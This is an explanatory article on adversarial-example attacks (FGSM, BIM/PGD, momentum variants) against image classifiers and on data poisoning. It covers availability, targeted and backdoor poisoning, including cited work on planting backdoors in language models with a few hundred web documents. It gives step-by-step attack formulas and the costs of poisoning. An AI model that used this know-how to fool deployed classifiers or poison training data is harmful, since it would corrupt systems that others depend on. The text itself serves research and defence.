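# FGSM, BIM and Carlini-Wagner adversarial examples, and whether training on them protects against poisoned data

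## Attacks at test time and attacks on training data

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a trained machine-learning model misclassify it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method (BIM) and the Carlini-Wagner attack are methods for making such inputs, most often images. They target a trained model when it is in use, which the literature calls test time. Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The standard defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which the model trains on them with their correct labels. Since at least 2020, researchers have asked whether this defence also protects models against poisoned training data.

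Both kinds of attack are older than today's neural networks. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004 and the first known poisoning attack, on software that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006. In 2013 two groups independently found that an attacker could compute adversarial examples efficiently by following a gradient. FGSM followed in 2014, and BIM and the Carlini-Wagner attack in 2016.

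### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier assigns an input x to one of a fixed set of classes. For a greyscale image, x is a list of pixel intensities, usually scaled to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A neural network with weights θ turns that list into one score per class, called a logit. A final operation, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for the classes dog, parrot and cat become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier assigns the image to the class dog. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes an attack built on the logits, so the difference between logits and probabilities matters for that attack.

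The loss, written J(θ, x, y), is a number that is higher the worse the model's output fits the correct label y. A common choice is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For the image above, the loss is about 0.41 if the image shows a dog and about 1.41 if it shows a parrot.

A model's loss depends on both its weights and its input. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts them in small steps to lower the loss on given inputs. An attacker can instead leave the weights unchanged and use the gradient with respect to the input to change the pixels and raise the loss. Backpropagation computes both gradients efficiently, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced FGSM, which uses the input gradient.

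A model that classifies two-pixel pictures shows the difference. It computes a score z = 2x₁ − x₂ and answers "dog" when z is positive. A picture of a dog with pixels 0.5 and 0.3 has a score of 0.7. With the loss ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the gradient with respect to the weights is −0.33 times the pixels, which is (−0.17, −0.10). The gradient with respect to the pixels is −0.33 times the weights, which is (−0.66, 0.33). A training step would therefore raise both weights, while an attacker would darken the first pixel and brighten the second until the score fell below zero.

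### Measuring the change

Most papers measure the size of a change to an image with one of three norms. If an attacker turns the three-pixel image (0.5, 0.2, 0.9) into (0.6, 0.2, 0.7), the change is (0.1, 0, −0.2).

- The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ. Here it is 2. (Strictly it is not a norm, but the name has stuck.)
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of 0.1² + 0² + 0.2², or about 0.22.
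- The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel. Here it is 0.2.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that an attacker or a defender allows, and its meaning depends on the norm. An L∞ budget of 0.2 would let the attacker above change all three pixels by up to 0.2 each. An L0 budget of 1 would allow a change to only one pixel, but that pixel could go from black to white. Many digital images store each intensity in 8 bits, so the smallest step on the 0-to-1 scale is 1/255. Papers often state L∞ budgets in these units, such as 8/255, which is about 0.03.

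None of these norms matches human perception perfectly. Carlini and Wagner declined to say which was best and built a separate attack for each. A model shown to be robust in one norm may therefore not be robust to changes that are small only in another.

### What the attacker wants and knows

A targeted attack tries to make the model predict a class the attacker chose in advance, for example by making it classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong answer counts as success.

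Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture, weights and any defences, and so can compute gradients directly. Few real attackers know that much, but NIST says this setting is studied because it tests a system against the worst adversary. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe the answers. In grey-box settings, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

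An adversarial example made against one model often fools another, a property called transfer, so an attacker's lack of access to a model protects it less than one might expect. The attacker can train a substitute model, use white-box access to compute adversarial examples on it, and send them to the target. Goodfellow and colleagues measured transfer between two handwritten-digit classifiers, an ordinary network and one also trained on FGSM examples. Examples made against the ordinary network produced an error rate of 19.6% on the adversarially trained one, while examples made against the adversarially trained network produced an error rate of 40.9% on the ordinary one. Examples computed from an ordinary network's own gradients produced an error rate of 89.4% on that network. Transferred examples were therefore much less effective here, but an attacker who can try many inputs does not need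 every one to work.

### Poisoned training data

A poisoner adds or alters training examples, and the victim then trains the model. Most of the literature concerns three goals, all of which *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with dogs and parrots.

Availability poisoning, also called indiscriminate poisoning, lowers the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. The crudest method is to flip labels, such as marking some training pictures of dogs as parrots and some parrots as dogs, so that the model learns the wrong boundary between the classes. Attacks that instead make small changes to correctly labelled inputs are called delusive attacks.

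Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one chosen input, which the attacker leaves unmodified. For example, the model still tells dogs from parrots in almost all other pictures, but it labels one particular photograph of a dog "parrot". An attacker can do this by altering pictures of parrots almost invisibly, so that the network's internal representation of them matches its representation of that photograph.

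A backdoor is a planted rule that makes the model output a class chosen by the attacker whenever a trigger pattern is present. For example, the attacker puts a yellow sticker on a small share of the training pictures and labels them all "parrot". After training, the model classifies any picture with the sticker as a parrot and classifies pictures without it correctly. The attacker must therefore alter both the training data and the input at test time.

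Papers use these terms inconsistently. In targeted poisoning, "targeted" refers to a chosen input, whereas a targeted adversarial example has a chosen output class. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguishes the two ideas by classifying which samples an attack affects separately from which errors it produces. Some papers, including *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), also use "targeted" for backdoors.

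Dirty-label poisons have wrong labels, as the flipped dogs and the stickered pictures do. Clean-label poisons, like the altered parrots, keep their correct labels, so a person who checks the dataset by eye finds nothing to correct. Attackers often can't choose the labels. In an example from NIST, anyone may submit files to a shared threat-intelligence platform for malware detection, but antivirus software labels them. Targeted poisoning is trivial for an attacker who controls the labels, since a few mislabelled examples suffice, so most research on it assumes clean labels. Backdoors can also be clean-label, but they typically need more poisoned examples than dirty-label ones.

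Experiments on poisoning often report two measurements. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that produce the attacker's intended result. For a backdoor, it is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Suppose a model classifies 9,400 of 10,000 ordinary test pictures correctly and labels 8,550 of 9,000 stickered pictures of other animals "parrot". Its clean accuracy is 94% and the attack success rate is 95%. A single targeted poisoning either works or fails, so researchers obtain a rate by repeating the attack on many targets.

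Both figures are necessary because a successful backdoor or targeted poison barely changes clean accuracy. Availability poisoning does lower it, and an owner with a trustworthy test set will usually notice. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* that a defender can adjust training against an availability attack until the lost accuracy returns, but has no such signal for tuning a defense against a backdoor.

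Poisoning is now a practical concern because large models learn from web data that no one can check in full. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the NSA and other US and allied security agencies, puts the cost of buying enough expired web domains to poison some image datasets at roughly $1,000, and in some cases as little as $60. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used 250 documents to plant a backdoor in language models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attempt to plant text through a web page's public comments has about a 0.13% chance of reaching a training set. At that rate, planting 250 poisoned documents would take somewhat under 200,000 attempted posts.

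### Carrying a test-time defence over to poisoning

Adversarial training might protect against poisoned data because many poisons, like adversarial examples, are small changes to an input. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, make this argument for clean-label availability attacks. If the attacker moved each training image by at most ε, then the original image lies within ε of the poisoned copy. A model that gives the correct label everywhere within ε of the copy must also give it to the original. The defender doesn't need to identify the altered images or discard any. Similarly, a model whose predictions stay the same under small changes should ignore a small backdoor trigger. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, describe this as a general belief that few earlier studies had confirmed.

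Adversarial training is harder to use against poisoning partly because of when the attacker acts. A test-time attacker has to work with the weights of a model that is already trained. A poisoner acts before training begins, so the defender generates adversarial examples from images that may already be poisoned. An adversarial example also has to make the model misclassify it, whereas a poisoned image only has to push the weights in a direction that helps the attacker, and the model may classify that image correctly. Geiping and colleagues concluded that the defence needed rebuilding for targeted poisons and backdoors, with simulated poisons in place of ordinary adversarial examples.

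The defender also has to choose a perturbation budget, ε, without knowing the attacker's. In Tao and colleagues' analysis, the guarantee no longer holds if the defender's budget is smaller than the attacker's, and it may be too loose to be useful if the budget is larger. The poisoner can also use a change that is small in a different norm from the defender's. For example, a white 4×4-pixel sticker on a black corner of a 32×32 greyscale image alters 16 of 1,024 pixels, which is small in L0, but its L∞ size is 1, the maximum possible and more than thirty times a budget of 8/255. Adversarial training does not address flipped labels at all. The image is unchanged, so its distance from the original is zero in every norm, and the defender trains on perturbed copies of it with a wrong label assumed to be correct.

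An adversarial example transfers when it fools a model other than the one it was made to attack. Whether adversarial training also protects against poisoned data is a question about a different kind of transfer, that of a defence to a threat it wasn't designed for. Neither kind implies the other. Poisoning attacks can also transfer between models. Cinà and colleagues note in their survey that most black-box poisoners craft their data against a surrogate model and rely on it to work on the victim's model.

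Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether adversarial training also protects against poisoned data. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that the more robust they made a network to adversarial examples, the more vulnerable it became to backdoor triggers. Tao and colleagues later found that adversarial training recovered much of the accuracy lost to availability attacks.

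## The fast gradient sign method: one step

FGSM changes every pixel of an image by the same amount, ε, and uses the gradient only to determine whether each pixel gets brighter or darker. It computes one gradient per image. Szegedy and colleagues, who reported adversarial examples for deep networks in 2013, had used a constrained optimisation that was too slow to run repeatedly during training.

### Deriving the step

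The attacker wants a change η, with no element larger than ε, that makes the loss J(θ, x + η, y) as high as possible. This is hard to solve directly for a neural network, because its loss depends on the pixels in a complicated way. FGSM replaces the loss with a linear approximation around the original image:

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

Here gᵢ is element i of the gradient ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y), the rate at which the loss rises as pixel i gets brighter. Each pixel has its own term in the sum, so the attacker can choose each ηᵢ separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is the largest allowed increase, +ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is the largest allowed decrease, −ε. The adversarial example is therefore

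x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

and the approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's elements. Implementations then clip the result, so that every pixel stays between 0 and 1.

For the two-pixel classifier from the previous section, whose score is 2x₁ − x₂, FGSM with ε = 0.25 changes the picture (0.5, 0.3) to (0.25, 0.55). The score falls from 0.7 to −0.05, so the model no longer classifies the picture as "dog". With ε = 0.2, the score would fall only to 0.1 and the attack would fail.

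FGSM uses the sign of the gradient because it limits the perturbation's L∞ norm. Under an L2 limit, the best step for the same linear approximation follows the gradient itself, so pixels with larger gradients change more.

For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the correct label with the desired class t and reverses the sign, so that the step lowers the loss:

x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t))

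A common choice of t is the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) calls this version Step-LL.

### Why small changes add up

Each pixel changes only slightly, but the effects of all the pixels add up. For example, suppose a linear model scores a 28×28 image using 784 weights whose mean absolute value is 0.05. With ε = 0.1, changing every pixel in the attacker's favor shifts the score by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. This lowers a score of 2 to −1.92. If a sigmoid converts the score to a probability, the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.13.

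Random changes of the same size have much less effect because they mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same magnitude, random signs typically shift the score by 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14, which changes the probability of 0.88 by less than 0.02. A classifier can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still misclassify an FGSM example with the same L∞ size.

Goodfellow and colleagues state the general rule that, for n pixels with a mean absolute weight of m, the score moves by ε·m·n. This shift grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. If the signs of the pixel changes are random, the shift grows only with the square root of n.

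### Logistic regression, where one step is exact

Logistic regression consists of a linear score wᵀx + b and a sigmoid. With the two labels written as y = 1 and y = −1, its loss is

ln(1 + exp(−y(wᵀx + b)))

The quantity y(wᵀx + b), the margin, is positive when the model is right. The loss falls steadily as the margin grows, so the attacker only has to make the margin as small as possible. Because the margin is linear in the pixels, FGSM's approximation introduces no error. The signs of the gradient are those of −y·w, and before any clipping the step reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. No other change within the budget reduces it further. The loss on the attacked image is

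ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(wᵀx + b)))

(Goodfellow and colleagues print this formula with y outside the whole bracket, which is correct only for y = 1.)

The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss to keep weights small. The weight decay penalty is the same however well the model classifies an image, but ε‖w‖₁ is inside the exponential, so it adds little to the loss when the margin is large. With ε‖w‖₁ = 3.92, an image with a margin of 2 has a loss of about 2.06 after the attack, while an image with a margin of 10 has a loss of about 0.002.

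Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. The model's error rate was 1.6% on ordinary test images and 99% on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25.

### Results on neural networks

The linear approximation is inexact for neural networks, but Goodfellow and colleagues found that one step still fooled most of the models they tried. Their softmax classifier applies a softmax to a single layer of linear scores. In a maxout network, each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. A radial basis function (RBF) network responds strongly only to inputs near certain learned points. CIFAR-10 contains 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes.

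| Model | Data | ε | Error rate on FGSM examples | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Averaging several models helped little. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks had an error rate of 91.1% on examples made against the whole ensemble and 87.9% on examples made against just one member.

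On MNIST, the budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, and the change is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed images whose values have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it isn't a tenth of the brightness range.

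Their best-known example used a much smaller ε, 0.007, to attack GoogLeNet, a deep network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. This is the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the pixel values to real numbers. The change was imperceptible, yet GoogLeNet assigned the picture to a different class. The example covers only one image, so it doesn't give an error rate.

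### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that extreme non-linearity creates tiny pockets of adversarial examples, scattered through the space of images as rational numbers are scattered among the reals. Nearly linear networks are easier to train, so designers choose components such as rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the larger of their input and zero. A network that behaves almost linearly around an image should be vulnerable to the same accumulation of small changes as the 784-pixel score.

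The success of a single linear step was their main evidence. They also varied ε along the FGSM direction for one MNIST digit and found that the logits changed in nearly straight segments and the wrong answers stayed the same over a wide range of ε. This result fits errors that fill a broad region better than errors in scattered pockets.

Linearity would also help explain transfer. If different models learn similar weights from the same task, a direction that harms one should harm the others. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a softmax classifier and an RBF network on examples that had fooled a maxout network. When the softmax classifier also misclassified an example, it predicted the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. The corresponding figure for the RBF network, which is much less linear, was 54.3%. The researchers acknowledged that linearity did not account for all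 the transferred mistakes.

Later work narrowed the claim. According to *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015), image networks act linearly only near images in which they recognise an object. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reproduces plots showing that the boundaries between classes are nearly straight around randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images.

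The strongest theoretical support comes from *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021), which studies networks with random weights and inputs of length √d, where d is the number of input values. With high probability, the output and the length of the gradient are both of order 1, and the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d. A step of roughly constant length along the gradient therefore reverses the sign of the output. With 784 pixels, √d is 28, so the step is 1/28 of the input's length, up to a constant factor. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to more kinds of network. These theorems concern untrained networks, and training could make the output surface more or less curved.

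### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the argument from dimension. The shift in a linear score grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score if the weights and pixels keep the same distributions. The shift of 3.92 in the example above changed the image's class because its score started at 2, but the same shift would not change the class of an image with a score of 40.

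To test this, they enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits required changes with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The classifier trained on the large images was therefore not noticeably easier to fool, even though they had about fifty times as many pixels.

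Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the noise, so an attacker who follows its gradient has to turn the black half grey and then white. A person would agree that the class has changed. They argued that even on MNIST, the changes that fool a linear model are visible and look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7. The change that fooled GoogLeNet looked like noise, so the two cases may have different causes.

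They proposed boundary tilting instead. Training images vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. A classifier can tilt its boundary along a direction of low variance with almost no effect on its accuracy, and the boundary may then pass very close to the data. In one of their calculations, the variance is 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other, and tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data. In their experiments, weak regularisation (too little restraint on fitting the training data) produced strongly tilted boundaries. Their mathematics covers only linear classifiers, so it shows only that tilting is a possible cause in deep networks.

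Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested linearity directly. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear within each one. They computed every region crossed by the straight line from an image to its FGSM example, and compared that line with one in a random direction. For normally trained networks on one of their two datasets, the FGSM line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as the random line. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so the FGSM line did not always cross more regions.

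They conceded that the linear explanation doesn't require exact linearity. The gradient only has to stay roughly constant along the line, so the line can cross many regions if their slopes are nearly the same. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line and found an average error above 250%. This is stronger evidence against the linear explanation than the number of regions. But all the FGSM examples in the comparison had fooled the network, so one step can succeed even where the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to most of the path.

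Networks trained to resist attacks are another difficulty for the idea that linearity alone causes the weakness, because they appear to be more linear but are harder to fool. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear regions along the same lines in such networks than in ordinary ones. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) reports that the loss surface becomes more linear as the attacks used in training take more steps. In the derivation of FGSM, the predicted rise in loss is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient, which suggests that a linear surface is hard to attack if its slope is gentle.

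Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute much of the problem to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap and interfere. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and changing robustness changed superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they showed only that adversarial training changed superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training removes non-robust features, which are predictive patterns that small changes can destroy, because they raise the loss under attack and interfere heavily with other features.

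Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric cause of adversarial examples. They estimated that the images a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a class vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural images of a class vary in about 20. A region with that many dimensions passes close to almost any image. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit non-robust features from those that do not. If this distinction is right, no single explanation would cover them all.

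Attackers can still exploit near-linearity, whatever the cause. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes an attack that uses a linear approximation at the original image to choose which wrong class to target.

### Where one step fails

Attacks with many steps work better than FGSM, which Salvatore and colleagues count as evidence against the linear theory. If the loss were perfectly linear, further steps would add nothing. FGSM measures the gradient once, at the original image, and then moves the full allowed distance in that direction. If the loss curves within that distance, the step can overshoot.

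Suppose that brightening a pixel by δ changes the loss by 4δ − 50δ². The gradient at δ = 0 is 4, so FGSM with ε = 0.1 brightens the pixel by 0.1. The linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.4, but the loss falls by 0.1. Brightening the pixel by only 0.04 would have raised the loss by 0.08.

Tramèr and colleagues measured this problem on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. On 1,000 random test images, Step-LL produced on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack did. The changes made by single-step and multi-step attacks also pointed in quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.13 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

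When the loss curves sharply near an image, the gradient there may not point in the direction in which the loss rises furthest. To get around this, Tramèr and colleagues moved each image a short way in a random direction before computing the gradient. They set ε = 16/256 and used half of it for the random move and half for the Step-LL step. The error rate of Inception v3 rose from 69.6% with Step-LL alone to 80.0%. For a version trained on Step-LL examples, it rose from 26.6% to 64.8%, which shows that much of that model's apparent resistance came from misleading gradients.

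A gradient can also become too small to use. As the probability a model gives the correct class approaches 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks towards zero. FGSM uses only the gradient's signs, so the shrinking wouldn't matter in exact arithmetic. But computers often store these values as 32-bit numbers, which can't represent positive values below about 10⁻⁴⁵. Once the correct class's logit exceeds every other by more than about 104, the computed gradient and its sign are exactly zero, and FGSM returns the image unchanged. A defence that only makes the logits larger can therefore appear to stop FGSM, while an attack that uses the gradients of the logits instead of the loss may still succeed.

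## The basic iterative method: many small steps

The basic iterative method (BIM), often called iterative FGSM or I-FGSM, applies FGSM many times with a small step. It computes a new gradient after every step, so it can change direction where the loss curves. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method and used it to test whether adversarial images still work after they are printed and photographed.

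### The algorithm

Kurakin and colleagues work with pixels that are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Given an image x with correct label y, a budget ε and a step size α, BIM proceeds as follows:

1. Start from the original image, x₀ = x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, ∇ₓJ(θ, xₙ, y).
3. Raise each pixel by α if its element of the gradient is positive, and lower it by α if the element is negative.
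4. Clip each pixel so that it stays within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of iterations.

As a formula:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₙ, y)))

For a pixel with original value x and proposed new value x′, the clipping rule is

Clip(x′) = min(255, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, x′))

The limits depend on the original image, not on the previous step. With ε = 16, a pixel that starts at 100 stays between 84 and 116, and one that starts at 250 stays between 234 and 255. If a pixel has reached 116 and its gradient is still positive, the next step takes it to 117 and clipping returns it to 116. If the gradient later becomes negative, the pixel moves back towards its original value.

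Kurakin and colleagues set α = 1, the smallest possible change to an 8-bit pixel, so the result is always a valid image without rounding. They set the number of iterations to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. This gives 5 iterations for ε = 4, 10 for ε = 8, 20 for ε = 16 and 36 for ε = 32. For ε = 2 the rule gives 2.5, which *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) rounds down. A pixel that always moves in the same direction reaches its limit after ε steps, so the rule usually leaves a few steps for corrections. Kurakin and colleagues describe it as a heuristic that also keeps the amount of computation manageable. Each iteration needs its own gradient, so at ε = 16 BIM takes about twenty times as much computation as FGSM.

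Many later papers instead divide the budget evenly over T iterations, setting α = ε/T. No pixel can then exceed the budget, but a pixel reaches its limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. Steps that are too small for the budget can make an iterative attack weaker than FGSM. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports this for cybersecurity classifiers attacked with steps of 0.01. At that step size, an input value needs at least 30 steps to use a budget of 0.3. The attack grew stronger as the step size increased and overtook FGSM at about 0.05.

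### The least-likely-class variant

BIM as described above is untargeted, so it only makes the correct class less likely. That is enough for MNIST or CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are quite distinct. ImageNet has many very similar classes, so an untargeted attack may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

Kurakin and colleagues therefore added a targeted version. It first finds the class to which the model gives the lowest probability on the original image, written y_LL, and then lowers the loss for that class:

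xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ − α·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₙ, y_LL)))

The target, clipping rule, step size and number of iterations all stay the same throughout. The least likely class is usually very unlike the correct one, so a successful attack produces a larger mistake, such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane. Step-LL, from the previous section, is the one-step version of this attack.

### What iteration gains, and what it misses

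A loss with only two inputs shows the difference between one step and many. Let x₁ and x₂ be the changes to two pixels, each between −1 and 1, and let

J = x₁ + x₂ − 3x₁x₂

The gradient of the loss J is (1 − 3x₂, 1 − 3x₁). At the original image, (0, 0), J is 0 and the gradient is (1, 1). FGSM with ε = 1 therefore jumps to (1, 1), which lowers the loss to −1.

BIM with a step of 0.25 first moves to (0.25, 0.25), where J is about 0.31 and both elements of the gradient are still positive. The second step moves to (0.5, 0.5), where J is 0.25 and both elements of the gradient are negative. The third step returns to (0.25, 0.25), and BIM then alternates between these two points for as long as it runs. Recomputing the gradient at each step lets BIM avoid FGSM's overshoot and raise the loss a little, but the highest loss within the budget is 3, at the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

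BIM can't reach either corner from (0, 0), because the two pixels always have the same gradient and so move together. Smaller steps would only bring it closer to (1/3, 1/3), a saddle point where J is 1/3. From there, the loss falls if both pixels move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions.

A slightly different starting point is enough to escape. These are the same steps of 0.25 from (0.1, −0.1):

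| Step | x₁ | x₂ | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.85 | −0.35 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −0.60 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 1.00 | −0.85 | 2.70 |
| 6 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 3.00 |

After the first step, x₁ is above 1/3 and x₂ is below it, so the two pixels have gradients of opposite sign. They move apart until clipping stops them at the corner.

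Some new starts fail too. From (0.05, 0), both pixels pass 1/3 in the same step, and BIM falls into another loop. This happens about 12% of the time if the start is uniformly random within the budget, so three independent starts all fail only about 0.2% of the time.

### Projected gradient descent

In research on adversarial examples, projected gradient descent (PGD) usually means BIM from a random starting point within the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this version standard for both testing models and adversarial training. An attacker can restart it several times and keep the result with the highest loss.

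The name comes from a general method in optimisation, which takes a gradient step and then replaces any point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside it. That replacement is the projection. Under an L∞ budget, clipping each pixel finds the nearest allowed point, so BIM already includes a projection. (The attack raises the loss, so the "descent" is on the negative of the loss.)

Because of this overlap, authors often use the two names interchangeably. Mądry and colleagues call multi-step FGSM "essentially" PGD, and Akhtar and Mian call BIM equivalent to the L∞ version of PGD. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, credit the "PGD-attack" to both groups and let it start at either the original image or a random point. In CleverHans, a software library of attacks, a single class implements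 BIM with the random start off and Mądry and colleagues' attack with it on. A result labelled "PGD" may therefore come from either method.

Both attacks use only the sign of the gradient, so strictly neither is textbook projected gradient descent. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, point out that this amounts to dividing each element of the gradient by its own magnitude. Such steps may not converge even on simple convex problems. The loop between (0.25, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5) is an example, because the loss along that line has a single peak and the steps never settle on it.

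How much the starting point matters depends on the model. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many points, often far apart, but with very similar losses, much as the two best corners in the example both have a loss of 3. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does. Restarts still helped somewhat. On their adversarially trained MNIST network, accuracy was 93.2% after 40 steps from one random start, and 20 restarts reduced it to 90.4%. Taking 100 steps from a single start reduced it only to 91.8%.

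The starting point matters more for a model whose gradients are misleading near the original image. Tramèr and colleagues also compared their random-start version of Step-LL, described in the previous section, with two gradient steps from the original image. Against the Inception v3 network trained on Step-LL examples, the two gradient steps gave an error rate of 58.3%, 6.5 points lower than the random-start attack, so a random direction was a more useful first step than the gradient. Against the ordinary Inception v3, the two gradient steps gave an error rate of 86.3%, 6.3 points higher than the random-start attack.

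A random start can also put a pixel at the wrong end of the allowed range, which is 2ε wide, so the pixel may have further to travel. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01, so no pixel could move more than 0.4 in a range 0.6 wide. Current settings often allow more movement. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used 20 steps of 0.25ε with three random restarts, which lets a pixel cross the whole range more than twice. In those experiments the loss levelled off before the twentieth step.

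### Momentum and step-size rules

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, changed the direction of each step. Their attack keeps a running total of past gradients, g, and moves the pixels according to its sign:

gₙ₊₁ = μ·gₙ + ∇ₓJ(θ, xₙ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(θ, xₙ, y)‖₁

The factor μ sets how much of the earlier total carries over, and μ = 0 gives ordinary BIM. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm stops unusually large gradients from dominating the total. Dong and colleagues added momentum to steady the attack's direction and get it past poor local maxima, and the resulting examples also transferred better between models. Momentum would not fix BIM's failure at (0, 0) in the two-pixel example, because the two pixels would still have equal totals.

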